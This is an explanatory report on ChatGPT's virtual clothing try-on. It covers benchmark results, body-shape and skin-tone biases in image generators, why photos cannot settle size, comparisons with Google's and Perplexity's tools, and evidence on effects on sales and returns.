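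*VTEdit-Bench* comes from researchers at Chinese universities and a research academy and has 24,220 test pairs. Liang and colleagues compared eight general editors with seven specialised try-on models. All were open models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o appears only as the grader. (Its rankings agreed with those of human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.) It marked the person, the clothes and the image quality out of 5, and the lowest of the three marks counted as the overall score:

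| Task | Best specialised model | Best general editor |
|---|---|---|
| Product picture, one person | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| Product picture, person not facing the camera | 2.73 | 3.99 |
| Product picture, several people | 1.65 | 3.56 |
| Garment from a photo of someone else wearing it | 2.25 | 2.06 |

The general editors handled awkward photos much better, which is encouraging for a tool that accepts whatever selfie the user has. The last row is less encouraging because some models confused the person who should wear the garment with the person already wearing it, and one editor scored only 1.6 out of 5 for preserving the right person. ChatGPT users who upload a screenshot of a jacket on somebody else are asking for this harder task, so a picture of the jacket alone would be safer.

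Colour errors are common. *PROMO* (2026), which presents another specialised model, reports inconsistent colours and prominent artefacts from three general editors. Chen and colleagues show GPT-Image-1.5 changing the colour of a pair of sweatpants, and Seedream drawing a logo that doesn't match the one on the coat. They chose these examples to make their own model look good, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. In *Beyond Global Realism* (2026), people judge a garment's colour, fine detail and logo separately. Shoppers could do the same when comparing a try-on image with the merchant's photo.

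Experts may prefer pictures from a general-purpose image editor. In *Garments2Look* (2026), Google's Nano Banana trailed the best specialised models on one dataset of whole outfits, partly because it didn't keep people's poses exactly. But three fashion experts who compared 500 results from five models preferred Nano Banana's in 66% of cases. A picture can evidently be attractive without being the most accurate, though accuracy is more useful to a shopper.

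None of these tests covers Images 2.5 or 2.6, so the results are probably a rough lower bound for what OpenAI's current generator can do. The researchers at Alibaba wrote their own instructions for OpenAI's models and set the quality to high. OpenAI doesn't publish what its "Try on" button sends, so the button may not produce the best pictures the generator can make.

### Slimmer bodies and lighter skin

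Morris (2025), in *Google will now let U.S. residents virtually try on clothes*, reported a different kind of error in a rival tool. In Fortune's own tests, Google's tool "shaved several pounds off of us". Morris doesn't say how many people tried the tool, what their builds were or which clothes they chose, and Google may have changed the model since July 2025. Still, the error is worrying because shoppers may not want to notice that a picture makes them look slimmer.

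The AI search company Perplexity launched a try-on tool in November 2025. In TechRadar's *Perplexity AI's new clothes try-on tool takes on Google*, the reviewer first uploaded only a selfie, and Perplexity offered to put the reviewer's head on a generic body that didn't match. With a full-body photo, it made an avatar shaped like the reviewer. The reviewer's verdict was "surprisingly accurate", but the review doesn't mention trying on any of the real garments, which would have tested that accuracy. The review does support giving ChatGPT the full-body image that Oberoi was asked for.

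One plausible cause of slimming is the training pictures. Ning and colleagues write that public try-on datasets lean towards tall, slim professional models, so generators tend towards an average result on other bodies. *SizeGAN* (2022) noted that the widely used VITON dataset mostly shows small-size models, and its researchers couldn't find matching photos of plus-size garments and people wearing them. It isn't known whether OpenAI's training pictures have the same slant. The high marks for likeness in Alibaba's test don't rule out slimming, because one mark covers face, pose and body shape together, and a grader could easily miss a few centimetres off the waist.

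Image editors can also change a person's skin colour. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open image editors on 84 portraits with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned skin, but AI graders found lighter skin in 62–71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72–75% for portraits of Black and Indian people and 44% for portraits of White people.

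Human raters saw the same pattern but a weaker effect. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the lightest, their average scores for the editors were about 3.2, while the AI graders gave the same pictures 3.5 to 3.6. The evidence for a difference between groups is therefore good, but the evidence for the exact percentages is weaker. The results also may not carry over fully to try-on, because changing someone's job is a more loaded request than changing their jacket.

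Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) came closer to testing try-on for accessories in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*. They used six image-editing models, none of them OpenAI's, to change hair, hats, glasses and pose in photos of celebrities, making four edits in a row. Most models added hats and glasses well, but they also made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as changing the hair colour when the instruction only mentioned the hairstyle. These changes were more common for men, particularly dark-skinned men, and for older people. However, the comparison by skin tone included only 16 dark-skinned men, and one of the two age comparisons included only eight older people.

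However, Wei and colleagues found little difference between groups in ratings of actual try-on images. The best system in their study scored 66.0 out of 100 overall for Black people and 66.5 for both White and Asian people. Both findings can be true because the volunteers rated how good the picture looked, and a picture can look good with the wrong skin tone.

To reduce unwanted changes to people's appearance, Seo and colleagues also added a written description of the person's skin tone, face and hair to the instruction for the editor with the most drift. On a five-point scale of racial change, this lowered the score by 1.48 points for portraits of Black people and by 0.06 points for portraits of White people. ChatGPT users who upload a garment in a conversation could ask it to keep their skin tone and build unchanged, although this may work differently with OpenAI's model.

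Two months after the launch, no one seems to have published a test of ChatGPT's try-on across different body shapes or skin tones. Oberoi's article shows one person in several outfits but doesn't compare the pictures with the real clothes.

### Why one photo can't settle the size

A camera records how large something looks, which depends on its distance as well as its size. For a simple camera, the height of a person in the picture is:

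image height = focal length × real height / distance

Two people of different sizes can look the same in a photo. Someone 1.60 m tall standing 2.00 m from the camera appears as tall as someone 1.80 m tall standing 2.25 m away, because height divided by distance is 0.80 for both. If they have the same proportions, they also look equally wide, but the taller person is 12.5% larger in every dimension. A 72 cm waist on the shorter person corresponds to an 81 cm waist on the taller one, a difference of roughly two clothing sizes.

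A door frame in the background or knowing the user's height could help establish scale, but a photo from the front doesn't show how deep the body is. For example, an elliptical waist 30 cm wide measures about 79 cm around if it is 20 cm from front to back, and about 88 cm if it is 26 cm.

The product picture has the same problem. Shops commonly use one set of photos for every size, so the picture of a coat is the same whether the shopper wants a small or an extra large. Ning and colleagues add that sizes such as S and L vary between brands.

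OpenAI's published steps don't include entering body measurements or a garment size, and Oberoi doesn't mention the app requesting them. A shopper who plans to order a size up has no reason to expect a different image from the same two pictures.

Users could type their size into the conversation, but this may not help much. When Ning and colleagues described the garment size and body size to Nano Banana, it produced what they call a "neutral fit", in which the clothes looked as though they suited every body.

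Their own approach was to teach a model what a bad fit looks like, using simulated clothes:

1. Software puts a medium-size garment on a virtual body of average shape and lets the cloth settle.
2. It gradually changes the body to one of 16 combinations of height and build, and then to a new pose, while simulating how the cloth stretches and hangs.
3. The researchers train an image editor on 78,080 examples made this way, each with a description such as "slim, medium-short".
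4. They train it further on 4,000 examples based on shop photos, so that the fabric looks real.

To test the result, they photographed five men and five women of various builds wearing 14 medium-size garments, and compared the generated pictures with those photos, which the journalists hadn't done. An AI grader scored four aspects of fit out of 5, including where the garment sits on the body and how tight it is, and ignored how realistic the picture looked. FitVTON, which was built for this purpose, averaged only 3.08, compared with 2.82 for Nano Banana and 2.30 for CatVTON. Nano Banana did worst with trousers and skirts, at 2.45.

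Nano Banana did get the best mark for tops on one aspect, the absence of odd pulling, wrinkles and collapsed fabric. Ning and colleagues explain that a commercial model can draw smooth, believable garments with few such flaws. This can mislead shoppers, because smooth fabric normally suggests that a garment fits, but here it may only reflect a good image generator. Ning and colleagues didn't test an OpenAI model, but ChatGPT's button gives its generator no more information about size than Nano Banana had.

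FitVTON can't take measurements in centimetres either, only descriptions of broad body types. *FitControler* (2025) offers slim, regular and loose versions of men's short-sleeved shirts, and tapered and straight trousers. A user can see how a different cut looks, but not whether trousers with a 34-inch waist will button.

### What size recommendations use instead

Size-recommendation tools on shops' websites work mainly from numbers, typically the shopper's height and weight. They often also ask for age, body shape or the size the shopper wears in a familiar brand. They can combine those answers with the garment's measurements and records of which sizes similar customers kept or returned. Some tools estimate body measurements from photos, but they usually also ask for the user's height to set the scale.

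The basic way to check fit is to subtract the body's measurement from the garment's. Tailors call the difference ease. A coat that measures 104 cm around the chest leaves 10 cm of ease on a 94 cm chest, enough for a sweater underneath. On a 102 cm chest it leaves 2 cm, and the shopper will probably want the next size up. Ning and colleagues suggest comparing the chest, waist, hips, garment length and sleeve length.

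OpenAI advises shoppers to check the merchant's measurements. Often the easiest way is to measure a coat that already fits and compare it with the size chart. Some charts give the width of the garment lying flat, from armpit to armpit, so 52 cm means 104 cm around. Stretchy clothes such as swimsuits and leggings can be several centimetres smaller than the body and still fit well.

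## How does it compare with try-on tools from Google and others?

Google let shoppers try on clothes in their own photos more than 16 months before OpenAI did, and now offers the feature in at least 13 countries and territories. Its tool is mainly a button on shopping listings. Perplexity's tool, launched in November 2025, also starts from a listing but requires a subscription. Unlike Google's button, ChatGPT's works for accessories, and ChatGPT can look for similar items in the same conversation.

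### Google's head start

Google's earliest version showed clothes on a range of professional models rather than on the shopper's own photo, so shoppers had to look for a model built roughly like themselves, according to TechBriefly's *Google's AI can now dress you virtually* (2025). Campaign Asia's *Google expands virtual try-on across key APAC markets* dates this version to July 2023. It covered tops and dresses by September 2024 and added skirts and trousers in March 2025, according to The Keyword's *Google launches virtual try on feature to all U.S. users*.

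Google announced try-on with the user's own photo at its I/O developer conference on 20 May 2025, according to Axios' *Google upgrades AI tools for shopping* (2025). The tool began as an experiment in Search Labs, where people can test unfinished features. US users could upload a full-length photo and try on shirts, trousers, skirts and dresses, according to Google's *Shop with AI Mode, use AI to buy and try clothes on*.

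Google's try-on tool became a regular feature in the US on 24 July. Buckley (2025) announced in *Try on styles with AI, jump on great prices and more* that it worked on listings in Search and Google Shopping, and on clothes in Google Images. By then Google had also released Doppl, an experimental app that could make videos as well as still pictures.

Google then brought its try-on tool to Canada and added shoes on 8 October, according to Buckley's *You can now virtually try on clothes and shoes* (2025). Buckley published a nearly identical post for Australia a day later. Search Engine Land's *Google’s virtual try-on adds shoes, expands internationally* lists Japan in the same expansion. On 3 December, Google announced the tool's arrival in two more countries in *Virtual Apparel Try On tool comes to the UK and India* (2025).

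About a week later, Google began letting US shoppers start with a selfie, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Virtual Try On Tool Lets You Visualize Yourself in Any Outfit* (2025). In June 2026, Google extended the tool to Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and New Zealand.

### Perplexity's paid version

Perplexity launched its try-on tool on 26 November 2025, a week before Google's reached the UK and India. Exciting Commerce (2025) quotes the announcement, which offered try-on to all Pro and Max subscribers. They upload a photo, which Perplexity turns into an avatar, and then click "Try it on" on a product. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity releases virtual try on avatar for shopping on iOS* described the feature as early access for US users, so it may not have reached every subscriber at once.

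With Perplexity's tool, TechRadar's reviewer could try on only one piece at a time and never got the try-on button for full suits or costumes. Google's tool handled multiple pieces and full outfits better but took noticeably longer than Perplexity's, which needed less than a minute. This was one person's experience in 2025, and either company may have changed its tool since.

### The three tools side by side

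The Perplexity column gives the terms at launch, so anyone thinking of subscribing for this feature should check that they still apply.

| | Google's "Try it on" | Perplexity (November 2025) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offered with the user's own photo | May 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Photo | Full-length; a selfie is enough in the US | Selfie or full-body photo | Selfie, according to OpenAI; the app also asked Oberoi for a full-body photo |
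| Items | Tops, bottoms, dresses, jackets and shoes | Single garments | Clothes and accessories |
| Countries | At least 13 countries and territories | No country list in the announcement | Reportedly worldwide; no official list |
| Price to the user | Free, as part of Google Search | Subscription, from $20 a month | No paid plan mentioned as a requirement |
| Image model | Custom model for fashion | Not stated in the announcement | ChatGPT Images, a general image model |
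| Purchase | Merchant's website, or Google's own checkout in some countries | Merchant's website or a PayPal checkout in Perplexity | Generally the merchant's website |

Sources disagree on whether Google's tool works with accessories. Sagcal's *You can now try on clothes and accessories virtually with Google* (2026), reporting from the Philippines, says it works with bags and other accessories. But Google's help page excludes accessories, lingerie and swimwear. Google's announcement for Malaysia, *You can now virtually try on clothes and shoes* (2026), came out the same week as Sagcal's article and mentions only clothes and shoes. Google is more likely to be right about its own tool, so someone choosing sunglasses or a handbag has a good reason to use ChatGPT instead.

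ChatGPT may also offer make-up try-on through a separate tool. In June 2026, L'Oréal announced that it would bring try-on for its Maybelline brand to ChatGPT (Ticong, 2026, *ChatGPT Gets a Maybelline Makeup Try-On Tool*).

### What Google does with a selfie

A shopper in the US who has no full-length photo can ask Google to make one. Google's *Generate a digital version of yourself to virtually try on clothes* sets out the steps:

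1. The shopper uploads a selfie and selects their usual clothing size.
2. Nano Banana, Google's general image model, generates several studio-like pictures of them at full length.
3. The shopper chooses one as the default photo for trying on clothes.

The clothing size gives Google a clue about the shopper's build that a selfie doesn't. But it describes the shopper, not the garment, and Google still refers shoppers to size charts. Shoppers may also be tempted to pick the most flattering picture in step 3, and they would then see every garment on a flattering version of themselves.

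People who don't want to upload a photo can see clothes on Google's models, who have a range of body types. For people who do upload one, Google gives more detailed advice than OpenAI. It recommends good lighting, an uncluttered background, visible hands and fitted clothes, because baggy ones may distort the result. Much of this advice would probably help in ChatGPT too.

### A fashion model or a general one?

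Google says its custom model accounts for how different materials fold, stretch and drape on different bodies. A Google product manager told Campaign Asia the system uses 3D modelling from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and was trained on data from millions of products.

A specialised model has an advantage when the task is always the same, because its developers can train it to avoid the mistakes that matter to shoppers, such as changing a neckline. A general model like ChatGPT Images can more easily handle unusual requests, such as adding a hat the shopper photographed at home.

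It's hard to say which makes more accurate pictures, because nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two buttons. The published tests that placed OpenAI's and Google's models close together used Nano Banana, but Google says its shopping button runs on the custom model, so those results are of little use for comparing the buttons.

### Starting from a listing or a conversation

With Google's button, shoppers normally find a product first. Someone who searches for a denim jacket can open a listing, tap "Try it on", and do the same with the next jacket. This is quick if they know what to search for, but it works less well if they only know they need something for a cold outdoor wedding.

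ChatGPT can help with that earlier stage. The shopper can describe the wedding, get suggestions, try one on, and then ask for something warmer or cheaper. They can also start with a picture of an outfit, as Oberoi did.

But Google had already connected finding clothes in a picture with trying them on. In February 2026, seven months before ChatGPT offered try-on, it updated Circle to Search, a phone feature for searching with whatever is on the screen. Kharbanda (2026), in *See the whole picture and find the look with Circle to Search*, announced that it could search for several items in one picture at once. Android Authority's *Circle to Search just made impulse buys so much more dangerous* (2026) reports that the update let users break an entire outfit down into separate items and added a "Try it on" button to the search results. For example, a user could circle an actor's outfit, pick out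 a similar jacket and try it on.

Google's chatbot app, Gemini, also offers a closer equivalent to ChatGPT's uploads. On 19 October 2026, Google explained how Sydney Bordonaro, a stylist for professional athletes, uses the app. Rijo (2026) describes the method in *Google shows Gemini fitting shoppers into outfits built from screenshots*. Bordonaro uploads a photo of a client with pictures of the clothes, and Gemini combines them into one image. Bordonaro can then ask for changes, such as loafers instead of boots, without starting again. Google suggests that ordinary shoppers do the same with screenshots of things they want to buy.

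Rijo points out that Google's post doesn't connect this with product listings, and nothing in it suggests that Gemini identifies the item or links to a seller. One of Google's suggested requests, "keep this outfit, but change the jacket to dark denim", may produce a picture of a jacket that nobody sells. The same can happen when ChatGPT users ask for a coat in a different colour. In Oberoi's test with an outfit photo, however, ChatGPT supplied products to buy along with the try-on.

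Google has most of the same features, but in separate products: the try-on button in Search, the outfit finder in Circle to Search and free-form editing in Gemini. ChatGPT is more convenient because a shopper can do all of this in one conversation without knowing which tool to use, though Google could copy that without inventing much.

### Where the shopper pays

Google's try-on announcements for Canada and Malaysia describe a shop button that sends the user to the merchant's website. Google has since been adding ways to pay without leaving its services. On 15 October 2026, two weeks after OpenAI launched try-on, Google introduced a shopping cart in the US that takes payment inside Search and the Gemini app. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the cart would come next to Canada, Australia and the UK, but not the EU.

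Google has also extended direct checkout in AI Mode, the version of Search that works like a chatbot. It was coming to Canada in early November, according to *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026). *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that it was available in those three countries by 1 December. Shoppers in all four countries may therefore be able to try on a jacket and buy it without leaving Google, if the merchant supports direct checkout.

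OpenAI, by contrast, has retreated from Instant Checkout. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) presents ChatGPT mainly as a way to work out what to buy.

Perplexity's checkout ran through PayPal. The retailer was the legal seller, or "merchant of record", and handled returns. In November 2025, Perplexity was making some features of its subscriber checkout free to US users of its Comet browser, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Try-on still required a paid subscription.

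### What shops can control

Google's try-on button doesn't appear on sponsored products. A Google representative told Campaign Asia that try-on doesn't affect how products rank. Google also lets any website owner opt out of having their site's images used for try-on. OpenAI's help page on shopping doesn't mention a similar option for merchants.

An opt-out presumably can't stop shoppers from taking screenshots. If someone uploads a picture of a coat to Gemini or ChatGPT, the shop may never learn that the shopper tried it on, or that the generated image showed the collar incorrectly.

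### How much do size and experience help Google?

Google's product database, the Shopping Graph, had more than 50 billion listings in May 2025, and Google was refreshing over 2 billion of them every hour. Campaign Asia later put the total at more than 60 billion. Those figures cover products of every kind. Google says only that users can try on "billions" of clothing items. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for ChatGPT on its shopping help page.

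A large catalogue is most useful to people who want to browse or find something unusual in a particular size. It matters less to someone who has already found a coat, because ChatGPT users can upload a picture of it from any shop. The number of listings also overstates the choice if several shops list the same coat.

Google's 16-month head start should help it find common mistakes, since it collects user feedback and uses trained reviewers to assess the generated images. But Google still warns of errors in body shape, personal features and clothing details, much as OpenAI does. The head start also matters less when general image models improve as quickly as they have lately.

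Google, OpenAI and Perplexity don't seem to have published usage figures for try-on, which would show whether shoppers prefer one tool. Kharbanda says people make billions of Circle to Search queries a month, but that figure covers queries on all subjects. The market research firm Valuates expects the worldwide virtual try-on market to grow from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $27.7 billion in 2031, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Google brings AI updates to its virtual try on tool* (2025). That is growth of about 25% a year, but in money rather than users.

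Google benefits from shoppers' existing habits. According to Ammon News' *ChatGPT can now virtually try on clothes for you* (2026), Google and Pinterest have dominated the business of finding fashion ideas online and turning them into sales. Many shoppers will come across Google's button while searching for clothes anyway, whereas OpenAI first has to persuade them to start shopping in ChatGPT.

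## Does virtual try-on change what people buy and send back?

In the best experiment so far, a virtual fitting room increased sales and slightly reduced returns. But that fitting room worked from body measurements and recommended a size, which ChatGPT's try-on button doesn't do. Retailers and vendors have made many claims about generated try-on images, but few include a comparison that would show the images' effect.

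### Why shops want it

US retailers expected customers to return 15.8% of their 2025 sales, worth $849.9 billion, according to the National Retail Federation's *Consumers Expected to Return Nearly $850 Billion in Merchandise in 2025* (2025). Chain Store Age's *NRF* reported an estimate of 19.3% for online sales from the same survey. Both rates cover all types of goods.

Clothes are returned more often, but there seems to be no equally solid figure for them. Digital Applied (2026) puts clothing returns at 25–40% in an e-commerce guide, but warns that its sources use different methods. DHL's *Reverse Logistics Goes From Cost Center to Competitive Edge* (2026) mentions rates of 90% for some clothing, an extreme rather than an average.

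The share of returns due to size or fit is also uncertain. Digital Applied names size or fit as the main cause of clothing returns, and *Do Fit Opinions Matter?*, a study of product reviews at an online retailer, lists uncertainty about fit among the top reasons people give for high return rates. Neither gives a percentage. The share matters because a try-on image can't establish whether a size fits, so it can mainly prevent returns of clothes that fit but don't suit the buyer.

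Retailers' top priorities for 2026 were to sell more online and reduce return rates, according to the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). Virtual try-on is meant to do both. EMARKETER's *Retailers rely on virtual try-on to curb returns, boost conversions* reports that Levi Strauss, for example, is developing a generated try-on feature to increase conversion rates and reduce returns.

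### A randomised test with body measurements

Gallino and Moreno, in *The Value of Fit Information in Online Retail* (2018), tested a virtual fitting room with a large clothing retailer in Latin America. The tool, made by Metail, covered women's clothes. Shoppers entered their measurements to create a virtual mannequin and could then choose its hair and skin tone, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Value of Certainty*.

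The virtual fitting room worked with only some of the retailer's garments. When a shopper clicked on one of these, software randomly gave or denied them access to the tool. Keen shoppers were therefore about equally likely to end up in either group, so any large difference in sales should come from the tool.

Access to a virtual fitting room increased the conversion rate by 6.4% and order value by 1.6%, and reduced returns by 5.2%, according to *Leveraging Virtual Online Change Rooms to Increase Profitability*, an article for retailers. Ferguson, Shang and Galbreth (2018), in *View from Academia*, also report that it reduced the probability of a return by about 5%. They add that in a second experiment, the tool reduced orders for several sizes of the same product by at least 25%.

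These percentages are presumably relative, so a 5.2% reduction would take a 30% return rate to about 28.4%, not 24.8%. That would be a useful saving for a big retailer, but most returns would still happen.

Gallino and Moreno's online appendix shows a much larger difference in purchases. In the second experiment, shoppers with access to the tool bought 385,384 products, 22% more than the 315,050 bought by shoppers without it. For the garments that worked with the tool, the difference was 17% (14,142 against 12,095). Sales were higher in all eight categories, from 11% for dresses to 38% for knitwear, although the knitwear figure is based on only 429 items.

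The 22% is harder to interpret than the 17%. Garments that worked with the tool made up less than 4% of everything sold in the test, so nearly all the extra sales were of clothes that didn't work with it. Gallino and Moreno argue that the tool also increases sales of other products and makes customers more loyal. This may well explain part of the increase, since shoppers who used the tool also came back to the site more often. But their statistical test on these totals checks only whether the group with the tool bought more than half of the items. It treats every item as a separate decision, even though one customer can buy ten. The figures of around 5% seem a safer guide to what a shop could expect.

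The reduction in multiple-size orders probably wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT, because it depends on shoppers learning which size to choose. Someone who sees a good picture of themselves in a coat may still order the medium and the large. The increase in sales is more likely to carry over, if it came partly from shoppers feeling surer about how the clothes would look.

Tan, Chandukala and Reddy (2022), in *Augmented Reality in Retail and Its Impact on Sales*, studied cosmetics, where size doesn't matter. Augmented reality adds virtual objects to a live camera view, so shoppers can see a lipstick on their own face. Sales increased, especially for more expensive products and for customers who were new to the online channel or to the type of product. Tan and colleagues conclude that the technology works best when shoppers are most uncertain. By that reasoning, ChatGPT's button should increase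 sales of an expensive coat from an unfamiliar brand more than sales of another pair of the user's usual jeans. But showing how a coat hangs is harder than matching a lipstick's colour, so the finding may not apply to clothing.

### When the picture loses the sale

Shops usually photograph clothes on attractive models, so some retailers worry that try-on will disappoint shoppers. Xiong's *Want Customers to ‘TRY IT ON’?* summarises field experiments with two online clothing retailers, which Yang and Xiong published in 2019. Sales rose overall, and avatars personalised to the shopper also increased satisfaction after the purchase and reduced the return rate.

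However, personalised avatars led to more sales than generic ones only when the shop had removed its usual promotional photos, so Xiong advises retailers to replace those photos with the avatars instead of showing both. ChatGPT shows both, since the shopper starts from a listing with the merchant's picture. Xiong's summary gives no percentages, so it's hard to say how many sales a shop loses this way.

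Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual Fitting Room Effect*, found opposite reactions that don't show up in the average. They studied purchases from an online women's clothing shop in China that had added a virtual fitting room for some of its products. According to texfash's *Brands & Retailers*, the data covered more than 8,000 customers in the four weeks before the launch and the four weeks after. Shoppers supplied their measurements and a photo of their face, and the software made an avatar.

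Purchases rose among shoppers with a low body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and fell among those with a high one. The explanation was that an avatar resembling the shopper's own body could threaten their self-image, and they tended to blame the garment. Five laboratory experiments supported this, although the purchase data compared two periods and could also reflect other changes, such as a new season's collection.

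Giving the avatar a mannequin's face reduced the problem, but ChatGPT tries to preserve the user's face as closely as possible. If its images have the same effect, the feature could reduce sales at a shop whose customers are mostly larger, even as it helps a competitor.

People can also decide against a garment for the simpler reason that it doesn't suit them. *How Fit-Revealing Interfaces Reshape Online Demand* (2026) models this for try-on and for tools that show furniture in the shopper's own room. Reviews can tell a shopper that a shirt is well made, but not how it looks on them. In simplified form, the argument is:

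- Without the tool, a shopper buys if v + E(f) > 0.
- With the tool, a shopper buys if v + f > 0.

Here v is the product's quality minus its price, f is how well it suits this shopper, and E(f) is how well the shopper, before seeing it, expects it to suit them.

Suppose ten people are considering a coat that would look good on six of them. If it is cheap and has excellent reviews, all ten may order it unseen. Accurate pictures of themselves wearing it would reduce that to six orders and spare four people a disappointment. If the coat is too expensive for anyone to risk ordering unseen, the same pictures could lead to six sales.

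The paper therefore predicts that such tools raise demand for products that look like poor or doubtful value, and lower it for products that people would have bought anyway. It also suggests that many shoppers ignore the button because they have already made up their minds. The researchers fitted the model to weekly sales in five product categories on a large retail platform, including cabinets and air conditioners. In their simulation, the tool increased market share by 3.94% on average. That figure is for household goods, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect for clothes, but the reasoning applies to them too.

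### Who presses the button?

Vendors often report much larger effects. Sizebay's *Case study Sepiia* reports a conversion rate at the clothing shop Sepiia of 6.98% in sessions where shoppers used Sizebay's fitting room and 3.46% in sessions where they didn't. Sizebay presents this as doubling the conversion rate. For generated try-on, DRESSX advertises a 50% increase, citing a report on 1.2 million shoppers. That figure also comes from comparing people who used try-on with people who didn't.

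But people who are about to buy a coat have more reason to try it on than people who are passing the time. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Say 1,000 people visit a shop:

| | Keen shoppers | Casual shoppers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Share who buy | 10% | 1.25% | 3% |
| Press "Try on" | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Buyers among those who press it | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
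| Buyers among those who don't | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

The button has no effect on anyone in this shop, yet 7.5% of the people who press it buy something, compared with 2.3% of those who don't. A vendor could truthfully report that users of its tool were more than three times as likely to buy as non-users.

Researchers can address this bias by showing the button to a random half of visitors and comparing the two halves, including everyone who ignored it. Increasing the sample from 1,000 shoppers to 1.2 million would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

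Vendors who do this tend to report smaller numbers. WAIR's *AOV went down profit per visitor went up* describes a 30-day test in which half of a brand's shoppers could use WAIR's size adviser. Conversion was 3.88% with it and 3.63% without it, an increase of about 7%. WAIR says its tool "directionally outperformed" the alternative, a phrase companies often use when a difference could still be due to chance. Fit Analytics' *Case Study* reports that in another test of a size adviser, at the Brazilian brand AMARO, conversion rose by 2% and returns fell by 4%. These tools recommend sizes and don't show pictures, so the results can't be used to predict the effect of try-on. They do show that gains can be modest in a fairer comparison, even when the vendor chooses which test to publicise.

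The try-on company Catches expects brands to see a 10% increase in conversion, but this is even weaker evidence because it's a projection. Catches also promises brands a return of 20 to 30 times their investment. PYMNTS's *Retailers Bet on AI Fitting Rooms to Slash Costly Returns* notes that both figures come from Catches, whose tool had gone live on the luxury brand Amiri's website only in March 2026.

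### What shops report about generated images

Of the try-on features with a reported test, the one most like ChatGPT's is at Breuninger, a German fashion retailer. Shoppers upload a selfie, and Google Cloud's try-on model shows them wearing the clothes. *Fitting the future* (Menzel and Rascher, 2026) describes a six-week A/B test over Black Week and the holiday season. Shoppers who used try-on had a higher conversion rate and a higher contribution margin (sales income minus the costs that vary with each order).

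Menzel works for Google Cloud, which sells the model, and Rascher for Breuninger, which built the feature. They don't give percentages or the number of shoppers, or mention the return rate. More importantly, they compare people who used the feature with people who didn't. An A/B test would normally allow a better comparison, between everyone who was offered the feature and everyone who wasn't. Breuninger may have made that comparison too, but the wording leaves open whether its result has the same weakness as Sizebay's. Breuninger was still planning to add help with size.

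ASOS, a British online fashion retailer, has published more numbers, but they don't separate the effect of try-on from that of other changes. Its return rate fell by 1.6 percentage points, and PYMNTS credits part of the fall to try-on experiments. ASOS's *Interim results for the 26 weeks to 1 March 2026* (2026) instead attributes the fall to a new returns policy, which came with a tool that shows customers their own return rate and gives them shopping advice. ASOS's explanation is more convincing because the company has the underlying data and had good reason to praise its new try-on feature to investors.

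ASOS also reports about 9% higher net sales per customer and 10% more orders in early sample results from its redesigned app. Try-on was one of around 50 changes, along with a personalised home page and richer pictures, and it worked only on individual items from a limited part of the range. Even if the increases are real, they could have almost nothing to do with try-on.

The effect of virtual try-on is similarly hard to isolate at Zara. According to PYMNTS, Zara introduced a try-on tool in December 2025 alongside fees for returning online orders, and the combination helped discourage people from ordering several sizes. The fees could have had that effect by themselves. PYMNTS concluded in spring 2026 that no platform had published a definitive reduction in returns due to virtual try-on alone.

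### More sales can mean more returns

Even if try-on increases sales, it can also increase the number of returned parcels. The following figures are hypothetical.

If 3% of a shop's 1,000 visitors place an order and 30% of orders come back, customers return 9 of the 30 orders and keep 21. If try-on lifts the conversion rate to 3.3% and the return rate stays the same, there are 33 orders, of which customers return 9.9 and keep 23.1. The shop sells 10% more but also handles 10% more returns.

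For the number of returns to stay at 9, the return rate would have to fall to 9/33, or about 27.3%. More generally, if orders grow by a fraction g, the break-even return rate is:

new return rate = old return rate / (1 + g)

In this case, try-on would have to prevent one in eleven returns. That could be difficult if most returns are due to size.

The table adds the money, assuming that the shop earns $20 on each order a customer keeps and loses $10 on each one that comes back:

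| Illustrative case | Orders | Return rate | Returned | Kept | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No try-on | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 | $330 |
| 10% more orders, same return rate | 33 | 30% | 9.9 | 23.1 | $363 |
| 10% more orders, same number of returns | 33 | 27.3% | 9 | 24 | $390 |
| 6.4% more orders, return rate 5.2% lower | 31.9 | 28.4% | 9.1 | 22.8 | $366 |
| 10% more orders from flattering pictures | 33 | 35% | 11.6 | 21.5 | $314 |

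The fourth row uses the percentages reported for Gallino and Moreno's experiment. The higher sales nearly offset the lower return rate, so the shop handles about as many returned parcels as before. It still earns more, because customers keep more of what they order.

The last row shows what could happen if the generator makes people look slimmer or the fabric look better than it is. The shop sells 10% more but makes less profit, because some customers notice the difference at home and return the clothes. With these costs, profit falls below the original $330 once the return rate exceeds one third. A shop that tested try-on only by its conversion rate would count this as a success, because that rate doesn't include returns.

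The merchant normally handles returns, so these costs don't fall on OpenAI. OpenAI still has a reason to care, because shoppers who are repeatedly disappointed may stop using try-on, but it has less immediate reason than the merchant to notice a small rise in returns.

### Are there results for ChatGPT yet?

OpenAI's launch announcement and shopping help page give no figures for try-on's effect on sales or returns, and none of the retailers' results above involve ChatGPT's tool. Any return figures from the first week of December would also be incomplete, because some Christmas presents that customers bought after seeing them in ChatGPT will be returned later.

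Measuring the effect of try-on on purchases and returns requires data from both OpenAI and the merchant. OpenAI knows who used try-on, but the shopper generally pays on the merchant's website. The merchant can see which items were returned, but may not know whether the buyer had seen a try-on image. If a shopper saves a coat and orders it a week later on another device, neither company may be able to connect the order to the try-on.

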